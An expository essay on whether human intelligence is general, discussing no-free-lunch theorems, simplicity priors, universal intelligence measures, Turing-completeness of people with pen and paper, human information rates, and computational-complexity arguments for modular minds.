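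The Moon landings are hard to reconcile with the claim by Goldfeder and colleagues that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. If that range includes spaceflight, it excludes very little. The landings are weaker evidence about individual brains, because the astronauts took air and a radio link with them, and a vast number of engineers, with computers, had solved most of the problems beforehand. The example is also a success chosen after the fact, and nobody has a list of equally orderly places where people would have failed.

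### Weighting tasks by simplicity

In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) replaced equal weights with weights based on Kolmogorov complexity, so that a function's weight roughly halves with each extra bit in its shortest description. They proved that some learner then does better than 50 per cent on average, which means the no-free-lunch result does not hold under this weighting.

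Their proof uses a learner that guesses yes for the last few inputs if every answer so far has been yes. The function that always gives yes has a short program, whose length does not grow with the number of inputs, so it keeps a fixed share of the total weight. A function that gives yes until the last few inputs and then changes needs a program that specifies the exceptions. This takes more bits as the number of inputs grows, so the function's weight shrinks towards zero. The learner therefore gains more from the constant function than it loses to the exceptions, and on all the other functions it can at least match chance.

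Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", since it guarantees only some advantage, however small, to a learner that has already seen nearly all the answers. They proved a much better guarantee for a learner that always adopts the simplest function consistent with its data. When the training examples are a small random sample, its error rate is at most about twice the complexity of the function it is trying to learn, divided by the number of examples. For a function on a million inputs with a 100-bit description, 100,000 examples would limit the error rate to about 0.2 per cent (200/100,000), or around one per cent after allowing for the constants in the proof.

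The sample has to be fair. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a function that returns the first bit of a four-bit string. If the learner sees only the first eight strings in numerical order, 0000 to 0111, every answer is 0. The simplest function that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight strings.

Wolpert replies that a preference for short programs is just one more assumption about the world, so the result does not contradict his theorem. Lattimore and Hutter agree that this preference is a bias but call it universal, because it favours no style of structured problem over another. They have a point against Chollet, who needed the theorem to rule out general learners altogether. However, nobody could build Lattimore and Hutter's learner, since no program can find the simplest matching function in every case. A proof also cannot establish whether real tasks are simple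 in this sense.

### Learners outside their own domain

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) first tested whether the labels in real datasets have a pattern. A trained network gives a probability for each possible label, and a coding scheme can use those probabilities to store likely labels in very few bits. Goldblum and colleagues added up the bits for the labels, for a compressed copy of the network and for the code needed to run it. If the labels were patternless, the total would almost never be much smaller than the number of bits needed for a plain list. It was far smaller for most of the tables they tried and for two standard collections of photographs.

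They then took convolutional networks, which engineers designed for pictures, and trained them on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. Each column of the table became one pixel of an image. Neighbouring pixels had no special connection, so the networks' local wiring didn't help, but the networks still performed well. A mathematical guarantee based only on how far the trained network could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy. Local wiring had made some difference in the experiments with shuffled digits, but a broader preference for simple functions seems to explain most of the networks' success.

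Language models have a similar bias towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas, and this bias was stronger in the larger versions. Training on human writing may not be the whole explanation, because untrained copies of the older GPT-2, with random settings, also produced repetitive strings of 0s and 1s far more often than chance would.

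Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems should play no part in deciding how closely to tailor a learner to its task. They also argue that one system could include many specialists and choose among them. They calculate that if someone picked the best of 100 million models by accuracy on 20,000 test examples, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that this test would overstate the chosen model's accuracy by less than 3.4 percentage points. Goldfeder and colleagues, who still relied on the theorem in 2026, accept that a broad system might match a specialist by sending each task to a specialised part of itself. The two groups disagree mainly about whether to call such a system general. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland suggest that nature favours functions with small circuits, which would help explain why the real datasets were so compressible.

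These experiments used datasets chosen by people, who collect data about things they have noticed and hope to predict. If the world also contains structure that people cannot perceive, as LeCun suggested with his comparison to heat, it would not appear in a public collection of tables and photographs. The results are therefore good evidence that the tasks people care about have a lot in common, but weaker evidence about structured tasks in general.

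### A score for generality

Weighting by simplicity also makes it possible to define generality as a single number. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn it into this formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which may be a program or a person pressing buttons. Formally it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
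- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the same history.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 2^(−10), or 1/1,024, and every extra bit halves the weight.
- V(π, μ) is the expected total reward, the average that the agent would collect in that environment over many runs.
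- Υ(π), written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. With biased coins it may be better to guess none or two. Each pair of coins is a different environment, so an agent that notices the bias and adjusts scores better across the set than one that always guesses one. Legg and Hutter also point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the computer that beat him, would be useless until its programmers rewrote it. A measure that covers many environments includes this adaptability, which a comparison of playing strength, like the one between Carlsen and chess programs, leaves out.

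The environments cannot all have equal weight here, because there are infinitely many of them and, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains, no uniform distribution exists over such a set. Goldfeder and colleagues' objection about finite resources also applies here, but a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top.

The choice of programming language causes more trouble. It shifts program lengths by only a limited amount, but the length is an exponent in this formula, so a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of 2^100. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes his earlier proof that one can choose the reference machine, which fixes the language, to suit any given environment. For example, someone could design a language in which the program for chess against a strong opponent is the single digit 1, and every other program has to begin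 with fifty-one 0s. Chess would then have a weight of one half and everything else combined less than a million-billionth, so by this measure Deep Blue would be more intelligent than any human. Legg and Hutter suggested preferring a reference machine with as few internal states as possible, which rules out blatant cheating but still leaves more than one machine to choose from.

Nobody can calculate the score either, because no program can compute K in every case. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) accept that the measure is only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. So nobody knows what a person would score, or how a person would compare with a monkey or a language model.

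Even an exact score would not show whether people are specialised, because two agents can have the same total and fail at completely different things. A low total might also only reflect limits that any physical learner has. K measures the length of a program and ignores how long it takes to run or to discover. For example, a short program can produce the binary digits of the square root of 2, yet someone who had seen a thousand of them would guess the next one no better than chance. Most practical prediction software would do no better, so this failure is not unique to people.

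Failures that other learners do not share would be more revealing. For example, a program that tests whether the right half of a row of black and white dots mirrors the left half is almost identical to one that tests whether it repeats the left half, since only the direction of one counter changes. Yet people tend to notice the mirror image at a glance and check the repetition piece by piece. If most simple tasks are about as easy for people as their simplicity predicts, human learning is general in a sense that the no-free-lunch theorems do not contradict. But if there are many pairs like this one, and other capable learners find both tasks in each pair equally easy, then people have a learning bias that those learners lack.

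## Whether a person with pen and paper can compute anything computable

The main argument for human generality is that a person who can read, write and follow simple rules can carry out any program by hand, and so do any task a computer can, given enough paper and time. For example, someone who cannot see at a glance whether the right half of a row of dots repeats the left half can find out by comparing the dots in pairs and ticking them off. Even LeCun accepts that a person can carry out any program this way, so the dispute is about what that implies for human intelligence.

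### Turing's clerk

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living, and Turing modelled his imaginary machine on one. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), he compared a man working out a number to a machine with a finite number of conditions because, he wrote, human memory is "necessarily limited". *Turing and Post on Computability* (Epstein and Carnielli, 1989) reprints the passage in which he defended the comparison.

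Turing started with a clerk who calculates on squared paper. The paper can be one long strip, since the second dimension is only a convenience. The clerk uses a limited number of symbols and can take in only a few at a time. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. The clerk also has a limited number of "states of mind", such as having a 1 to carry. The clerk's next step depends only on the state of mind and the symbols in view, so a finite table can list what the clerk will do in every case.

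Turing then removed the states of mind as well, by replacing them with written notes. He imagined the clerk stopping after every step, leaving a note that explains how to continue, and forgetting everything. The paper then holds everything about the computation.

This is an argument that a machine can do whatever a rule-following clerk can. Hassabis needs the converse, that a person can do whatever a machine can, which is easier to establish. Any literate person can follow a Turing machine's table one step at a time, and a universal machine's table is enough to run any program. Yurii Rogozhin later found a universal machine whose table has only 22 lines.

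Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every machine, whether it will go on printing digits for ever, so a clerk who follows a fixed method cannot answer every such question, even with unlimited paper. Emil Post, who independently described a worker marking boxes and erasing the marks in the same year, regarded such results as a discovery about the limits of "Homo Sapiens" in mathematics.

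### What each side takes from the argument

Hassabis claims that a brain can *learn* anything computable, which is more than carrying out a program. The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people are "universal explainers" who can understand anything that any other being could. All universal computers can run the same programs, so in his view an alien or an AI could surpass a human thinker only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with tools.

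Deutsch says an ordinary laptop is a universal computer but not an explainer, and that nobody yet knows how to program it to become one, so his claim about people needs more than Turing's result. He argues that believing in phenomena beyond human explanation amounts to believing in the supernatural. But a phenomenon could have an explanation too intricate for anyone to grasp, even if someone could check every line of it. Deutsch would answer that people can break a long explanation into parts and find simpler ideas that summarise them. Scientists have often done this, but nothing guarantees that they always will.

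LeCun replied to Hassabis on X that a properly trained brain with an endless supply of pens and paper is clearly Turing-complete. According to a news item on Webull, a share-trading site, he added that such a brain is highly inefficient at most computational problems when resources are limited. He compared it to a neural network with only two layers, which can approximate any function in theory but usually needs too many units to be practical.

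Two months later, Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues described even the approximate Turing-completeness of human brains as "far from an obvious fact". This is compatible with LeCun's earlier concession, which was about a person with pen and paper rather than a brain alone. Without paper, a person has to keep the Turing machine's tape in memory. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite the classic estimate that immediate memory holds about seven chunks of information. People can store far more in long-term memory, but they cannot erase and rewrite it at every step. A laptop's memory is also finite, but it is so large and easy to rewrite that treating the laptop as a Turing machine rarely causes errors, whereas the approximation is poor for an unaided person.

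### How little it takes to run any program

Some systems that nobody would call intelligent are also Turing-complete. One is Rule 110, a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that all change at the same time according to a fixed rule. Each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
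|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, 01101110, is the number 110 in binary, which gives the rule its name. The table is one of the 256 Boolean functions on three bits. If the row starts with a single 1 among 0s, the next three rows contain 11, 111 and 1101. Further on, regular patterns appear, drift across the row and collide. In 2004, Matthew Cook, a former assistant to the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram, published a proof that these collisions can carry out any computation. The programmer has to encode the program in the starting row, on a background pattern that repeats endlessly.

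Rule 110, a row of cells updated using an eight-entry table, is Turing-complete, meaning it can run any program. So is the trading-card game Magic: The Gathering. Being able to run any program is therefore not a measure of intelligence and does not place people above either system. The invention of chess and the 747 is better support for Hassabis's case that human intelligence is general, because Rule 110 has produced nothing comparable.

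Wolfram drew a much broader conclusion in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). His principle of computational equivalence holds that almost every process that isn't obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other. A turbulent river's computations would then be as sophisticated as a brain's. Wolfram infers that human minds are distinguished by their particular senses, history, language and purposes rather than by their computational power.

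In later work Wolfram coined the word "ruliad" for the combined result of running all possible computations, and he places human minds in a tiny region of it. People notice the features of the world that an observer with limited computing power can keep track of, and a very different observer might notice others. His account of heat resembles LeCun's. Wolfram thinks gas molecules seem to move randomly because people cannot do the computation needed to decode their motions.

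Wolfram therefore agrees with Hassabis about what brains could compute in principle, and with LeCun that they occupy only a small part of the possibilities. However, his principle is a conjecture, since Cook's proof covers one rule and nobody has proved anything similar about rivers. As with LeCun's count of functions, any other observer of limited size would also occupy a tiny region.

### Following a program without understanding it

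Calculemus' *CT thesis*, a web page on the theory of computation, notes that carrying out a computation takes no insight or ingenuity. This is why the universality argument succeeds, but it also means the argument leaves out most of what people usually mean by intelligence.

In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony split the calculation of an enormous set of mathematical tables among three groups. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and a second group turned these into columns of simple steps. Several dozen workers, some reportedly former hairdressers, could then produce logarithms by adding and subtracting, without needing to know what a logarithm was.

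The philosopher John Searle (1980) made a similar point about language. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese following a rulebook so good that the written answers seem to come from a native speaker. Some critics reply that the whole system of person, rules and paper understands Chinese. Even if they are right, the person has not learned Chinese. Someone could likewise train a neural network to recognise cats by doing the calculations by hand, and what the training produced would be stored on the paper, not in the person's head.

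Learning from examples is harder than following a supplied program, and here Hassabis's claim is false if taken literally. Suppose a person predicts each digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s using any fixed computable method that always gives an answer. A program can run the same method and print the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the person gets every digit wrong, no matter how much time, paper and data they have. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar argument in 1963 against the idea of a universal method of prediction.

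Like the weaker no-free-lunch theorem, this result applies to every computable learner, so it is not evidence that people are specialised. But it means the claim that people are "capable of learning anything computable" is true only if someone can supply the program, or if the claim excludes some computable tasks.

Being able to run every program also doesn't help much in finding the right one. A person could try all programs in order of length, but the number doubles with every extra bit, and there are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits. Scientists and mathematicians find useful procedures much faster than this search would, so they must have good ways of narrowing it. The universality argument doesn't show what those ways are or how widely they apply.

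### Ten bits a second

The argument also assumes unlimited time. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second, equivalent to choosing one of 1,024 options every second. They count only differences that matter to the task, so hitting a key slightly harder when typing adds nothing, because it doesn't change the text.

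In one of their measurements, an expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten keystrokes a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit on average, which makes the rate about 10 bits a second. The New York Times (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers in the underlying study averaged 51 words a minute, which by the same calculation is about four bits a second.

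The typist's fingers might be the bottleneck. To check this, Zheng and Meister used blindfolded speedcubing, in which the competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, Tommy Cherry spent about 5.5 seconds inspecting the cube. A cube has about 4.3×10^19 arrangements, or about 2^65, so he took in about 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. His perception was hardly faster than a typist's fingers, and Meister said in The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'* that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck.

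The figure of about 10 bits a second is only rough, because estimates vary by task. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits a second for choosing among buttons to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. It lists speech at 39 but listening to English at only 13, and much of that gap probably comes from how thoroughly each calculation discounts predictable words. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long people saw them, and put the capacity of cognitive control at 3 to 4 bits a second. Even 50 bits a second would be tiny next to the billion or so that the sense organs collect.

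The main objection is that the estimate leaves out unconscious control of the body. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate". Paradromics, which makes brain implants, calculates that describing the positions of 14 groups of joints ten times a second takes about 465 bits a second. That calculation assumes each position is independent of the one before, although a knee rarely goes from bent to straight in a tenth of a second. Adjusting for this predictability, as Zheng and Meister did with English, would lower the figure considerably. Sauerbrei is probably still right about movement, but he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, also accepted the limit in comments to Scientific American, saying it was roughly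 the pace of casual typing or conversation.

All these measurements come from behaviour, and Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, raises the possibility that people may also have a faster inner stream of plans or ideas that never shows in what they do. Nobody has measured such a stream, and Zheng and Meister doubt that it exists, since people seem to pursue only one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, which fits LeCun's explanation of why people play badly compared with machines.

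The estimate also bears on LeCun's count of functions. At 10 bits a second, a person who lived for 100 years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes, about a hundred-thousandth of the 400 terabytes he allowed for the brain. LeCun would be unlikely to accept this as a limit on learning, because he stresses how much children learn by looking. Xie and Alanwar cite his estimate that a four-year-old has received about 10^15 bytes through the eyes. Zheng and Meister reply that very little of this changes the brain. In one experiment, kittens grew up seeing only roughly vertical stripes, and their visual cortex partly reorganised. Zheng and Meister calculate that a cortex perfectly adapted to those stripes would have gained only about two bits. But their calculation covers only the range of stripe angles, and a child presumably learns much else without noticing.

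### A billion steps by hand

Following a written program is the kind of slow, conscious task that Zheng and Meister measured. Picking one of the 22 lines in Rogozhin's table takes about 4.5 bits, so at 10 bits a second a person could manage about two steps a second. One step a second is more realistic, because the person also has to write and move along the tape. At that pace, a billion steps would take about 32 years without a break, or about 134 years of 40-hour weeks. An ordinary laptop can do a billion elementary operations in less than a second.

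A sensible clerk would work in larger steps, such as multiplying two digits, but would still be far slower than a computer. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second. Someone who assessed one position a minute, day and night, would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search.

People also make mistakes. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing imagined an exchange in which the answerer takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764, then gives 105,621 instead of 105,721. If errors are independent, a clerk who makes an average of one error per thousand steps has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake. Doing each step three times and taking the majority answer would raise that chance to about 97 per cent. Errors therefore do not rule out long computations, but repeating steps to avoid them makes the work even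 slower.

A modern computer might be billions of times faster than the clerk, but for a given method this factor stays much the same as the problem grows. If the time a problem takes grows exponentially with its size, large enough cases will be impractical for both. For other problems, people can build a machine to do the work faster, since instructions precise enough for a clerk are precise enough for a computer.

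The human ability to follow new written instructions is still unusual. Rule 110 can run any program, but only after an expert has encoded it in a long row of cells. A person can read a page of unfamiliar rules in ordinary language and start following them within minutes. Xie and Alanwar report that the psychologist Gary Lupyan and the cognitive scientist Benjamin Bergen call such a mind "programmable" rather than merely trainable. No other animal is known to follow written instructions, and many have trouble remembering the order of even a short arbitrary sequence. People can also write new instructions, and they have built machines to carry them out.

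### Whether pen and paper count

This argument depends almost entirely on writing, which most humans who ever lived did not have. "The Extended Mind" (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues that some tools are literally part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook to find his way to a museum. If he consults and trusts the notebook as readily as other people do their memories, Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat it differently. Critics answer that using a thing to think does not make it part of the thinking. Turing's clerk is difficult for both views because the note records everything needed to continue, so a different person could do each step and no one's memory would contain any of the computation.

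Whether to include tools affects both sides' favourite examples. Carlsen's defeats by chess programs count against human generality only if tools are excluded, because those programs are tools that people made. Nobody could design a 747 without drawings, calculations and other people's work, so it counts in favour only if tools are included. It makes sense to include tools when asking what humanity can eventually do, but to exclude them, or give both sides the same ones, when comparing a human brain with an ape's brain or an AI model.

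Schooling is harder to separate from the person, because its effects stay in the brain. Xie and Alanwar describe studies of the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no exact number words. The Pirahã can match large sets of objects one to one without error, but they fail when they have to remember the quantity. Number words apparently help people remember exact quantities. But once someone has learned arithmetic, it no longer depends entirely on language, since some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, can still do it.

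Reading is the best evidence against a strict version of the specialist view. Writing is too recent for evolution to have adapted the brain to it, yet learning to read makes an area of visual cortex respond selectively to written words. Most of the changes that come with literacy appear even in people who learn as adults. Goldfeder and colleagues think human adaptation is limited to evolved tasks, and reading does not look like one of them. They could reply that reading reuses cells that already recognised shapes, and that people invented letters that such cells can handle. That is plausible, but it would mean counting anything people can translate into small, distinct shapes as an evolved task, including every computer program.

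## Computational complexity as a limit on what minds can do

A person who can run any program still needs time to finish it, and for many problems that time grows so fast with the size of the input that extra speed hardly helps. Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, classifies problems by how fast the number of steps grows. Some psychologists and philosophers use it to argue that no mind could reason well about everything, so the human mind must consist of specialised parts. Others use the same mathematics to show that a mind made of specialised parts is just as hard to explain.

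### Polynomial and exponential time

Suppose a host planning a party has *n* acquaintances. Checking every pair for quarrels takes about n^2 steps. Going through every possible guest list takes 2^n steps, because each person can be on or off the list. The table shows how long each task takes at 100 steps a second, a speed *Tractable Cognition* (van Rooij, 2003) uses for illustration, and at a billion steps a second.

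| *n* | n^2 steps at 100 a second | 2^n steps at 100 a second | 2^n steps at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 second | 10 seconds | a millionth of a second |
| 20 | 4 seconds | 2.9 hours | a thousandth of a second |
| 30 | 9 seconds | 124 days | 1 second |
| 50 | 25 seconds | 357,000 years | 13 days |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 4×10^20 years | 4×10^13 years |

Each extra person doubles the number of lists, so the faster machine, at ten million times the speed, can deal with only about 23 more people in the same time. Working in parallel has the same limitation. If all 10^14 synapses in LeCun's estimate of the brain did a useful step at once, the brain could deal with only about 46 more people than if it did one step at a time.

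An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input size n, such as n^2 or n^3. An algorithm that takes 2^n steps runs in exponential time. An algorithm that takes n^100 steps would be useless in practice, but van Rooij notes that the powers are usually small for problems that have a polynomial-time algorithm. She also adopts the common assumption that all realistic computers, including neural networks, can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown. If so, a problem that takes exponential time on a computer also takes exponential time in a brain.

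### P, NP and NP-hard problems

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Given 300 names, a program only has to check 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every set of 300 users.

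A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Theorists usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by translating a known NP-hard problem into it. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, illustrate the method with a parent with a difficult schedule to arrange and a child colouring a map with three crayons so that no two neighbouring areas match. The parent could turn the schedule into a map, let the child colour it, and read the appointments off the colours. Because scheduling is NP-hard and the translation is quick, colouring maps this way must be NP-hard as well.

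Whether P equals NP is still unknown. Fortnow wrote in December 2026 that he believes the two classes differ and that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". AI systems had settled a related question the month before. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs, on the same day, that VP differs from VNP. This is a counterpart of the P versus NP question for circuits that add and multiply, and theorists had considered it a warm-up for the main problem since the late 1970s. Nearly everyone who applies complexity theory to the mind assumes that P and NP differ. If they were equal, and the algorithm for solving NP problems was fast enough to use, most of the arguments below would fail.

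### The tractable cognition thesis

Psychologists often describe a mental ability as a function from inputs to outputs and leave open how the brain computes it. For example, they might propose that people can tell whether any given set of beliefs is consistent. According to the tractable cognition thesis, such a description can be true only if a mind could compute the function in a realistic amount of time. This condition is much stricter than Hassabis's, which allows as much time as a task needs.

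In 2001 Marcello Frixione proposed that a theory of cognition is "realistic" only if its function can be computed in polynomial time, which rules out any theory whose function is NP-hard. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater had already argued this way against theories that model everyday reasoning as logic, because checking beliefs for consistency is NP-hard. Van Rooij points out that the probabilistic theories they preferred have the same problem. In a later talk, *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity* (2018), van Rooij listed apparently intractable theories of analogy, categorisation, planning, decision-making, grammar learning and vision. Either much of cognitive science is wrong, or the test needs changing, or perhaps the theories cover more inputs than people can handle.

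Van Rooij (2008), in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, proposed replacing polynomial time with fixed-parameter tractability. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in at most f(k) × n^c steps, where *n* is the size of the whole input, *k* measures one feature of it, f(k) depends only on *k*, and *c* is a constant. The function f may grow exponentially, but the number of steps stays manageable while *k* is small, even if *n* is large. In van Rooij's version of the thesis, a theory of a mental ability is acceptable if the function it says the mind computes is fixed-parameter tractable for features that are small in the situations people face.

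### A hard problem with an easy version

Suppose the host has 40 acquaintances and wants to invite as many as possible without inviting two people who have quarrelled with each other. This problem is NP-hard in general, and there are about 1.1 trillion possible guest lists. But if only six people have quarrelled with anyone, the other 34 can all come, and the host has to compare only 2^6 = 64 combinations of the six. The same method works if the host likes some guests better than others and wants the best party instead of the largest.

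Now suppose Uncle Fred has quarrelled with all the other 39, who get on with one another. The solution is obviously to leave out Fred, but the same method would have to go through all the lists because all 40 people are involved in a quarrel. A better choice for *k* is the number of people the host leaves out. An algorithm can then pick any quarrel and try leaving out each of the two people in turn. In each case it repeats this with a remaining quarrel, until no quarrels remain or it has left out *k* people.

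For example, suppose Ann has quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Cat, and Cat with Dan, and the host will leave out at most two people. The algorithm starts with Ann and Ben. If it leaves out Ann, the next quarrel is between Ben and Cat. Leaving out Ben as well doesn't work, because Cat and Dan would still both be there, but leaving out Cat ends both remaining quarrels, so Ben and Dan can come.

Each choice doubles the number of branches and uses up one of the *k* places, so there can be at most 2^k branches. If *k* is five, the maximum is 32, whether the host has 40 acquaintances or 4,000. Van Rooij gives the total time as about 2^k × n.

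A problem can still be hard when one of its numbers is small. If the host wants to spread some news by telling only ten of 100 acquaintances, the ten must be chosen so that everyone else knows at least one of them. Van Rooij notes that this problem is probably not fixed-parameter tractable for the size of the chosen group. There are about 17 trillion possible groups of ten to check, while choosing ten quarrelsome people to leave out would take about 100,000 steps (2^10 × 100).

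Van Rooij's version can be tested. In her 2018 talk, she recommended finding the features that make a problem hard and limiting the theory to inputs where those features are small. She then recommended checking whether they are small in daily life and whether people fail in the laboratory when they are large. *Tractability and the computational mind* (Szymanik and Verbrugge, 2019) describes several cases in which the polynomial-time version fails and the fixed-parameter version holds, but it also describes a social reasoning task whose difficulty for people did not match its computational complexity.

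A weakness of both versions is that complexity classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Pantsar, in *Descriptive complexity, computational tractability, and the logical and cognitive foundations of mathematics*, objects that people only deal with inputs of limited size, and that they use methods of their own, such as drawing diagrams. An exponential algorithm can be faster than a polynomial one on small inputs. For example, 2^n is less than n^10 for every whole number *n* from 2 to 58. Pantsar concludes that polynomial time is a rough guideline for theories of the mind, not a strict limit.

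### Whether intractability favours specialised minds

Choosing the action with the best expected outcome, given everything one believes, is NP-hard if the method has to work in every situation. Supporters of "massive modularity" infer that the mind consists entirely of modules, each of which deals with one kind of situation and ignores most of the available information. One proposed module detects cheating in social exchanges. Human intelligence would then be narrow in the sense that it relies on dedicated mechanisms. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues instead propose an "adaptive toolbox" of simple rules of thumb and an equally simple rule for choosing among them.

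Both groups assume that evolution produced a good set of modules or rules. Rich and colleagues asked how hard that would be. They defined an adaptation problem with a set of situations, the possible actions, and a score for each action in each situation. The task is to find a mind of the required type whose average score reaches a given threshold. For massive modularity, each module may use only a few bits of information about the situation, and the number of modules is limited so that the mind cannot simply be a list of the right answers.

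They proved that this problem is NP-hard by translating a known puzzle into it. The puzzle is to divide a crowd into groups of three, using only trios from a given list. A fast method that always found a good enough set of modules would also solve every such puzzle. Rich and colleagues proved the same for toolboxes and for minds that make the best use of limited computing power. They treat natural selection as a randomised search, and argue that randomness does not overcome the limits of polynomial-time computation.

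By contrast, a general-purpose reasoner is easy to evolve in this model, because one short program that tries every action and picks the best suits every environment. But a creature that ran this program would rarely finish deciding what to do. The hard computation has to happen either while the mind evolves or while it thinks, and specialisation only moves it from thinking to evolution.

Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018), in *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, had obtained related results for the toolbox alone. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* concludes in its abstract that adaptation would need "astronomical computational resources" to guarantee even minimal rationality.

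Van Rooij's 2018 talk includes a small example with ten events that may or may not be happening and 50 possible actions. A rule of thumb might be to read a book if it isn't sunny and a favourite book is on the shelf. A toolbox of such rules, with places for 12 events and nine actions, can be filled in about 2×10^27 ways. But getting half of all situations right depends on only five of the event places and three of the action places, which leaves about 12.5 billion combinations. A large population could try that many over enough generations, and since partly correct toolboxes also earn some score, selection could improve them step by step. The search is therefore easier than the first number suggests, although it becomes much larger if most of the events are rare.

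The proofs show that no fast process is guaranteed to find a good enough mind for every conceivable environment. Evolution had only the Earth's environments to deal with, it had billions of years, and most of the species it produced died out. Animals also clearly have well-adapted shortcuts, such as the reflex that steadies the eyes. So human modules could still have evolved, but the proofs undermine the argument that they must have evolved because nothing else would be tractable. Rich and colleagues suspect that evolution only partly adapted the mind and left people able to put together their own strategies.

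The argument for modules also assumes that a mind has to restrict itself to certain subjects to be fast enough. The guest-list algorithm is fast only when *k* is small, but it works just as well for choosing medicines that do not interact or exams that do not clash. A mind that used many algorithms like this would fail at problems with the wrong structure, whatever their subject, but could still be domain-general.

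### Approximate answers

A natural reply is that minds need only a good answer, not the best one. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, object to how psychologists use this reply. If a theory describes people as computing one function, but the proposed shortcut gives different answers for some inputs, the theory and the shortcut predict different behaviour. The shortcut therefore explains how people compute a different function, and the theory should describe that function instead.

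They also show that, if P and NP differ, any fast shortcut for an NP-hard problem is wrong about infinitely many inputs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could store the right answers to those inputs in a table and have a fast method that was always right, which would mean that P equals NP. However, the exceptions could all be inputs too large for anyone to encounter, so this result alone does not show that a shortcut would fail in practice.

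Finding an answer that is guaranteed to be nearly right can be NP-hard too. An example is finding the most probable combination of causes for an observation, as a doctor does with symptoms. Van Rooij's 2018 talk cites proofs that it is NP-hard to find a combination almost as probable as the best one, to find one whose probability exceeds a fixed level, and to find one that resembles the best.

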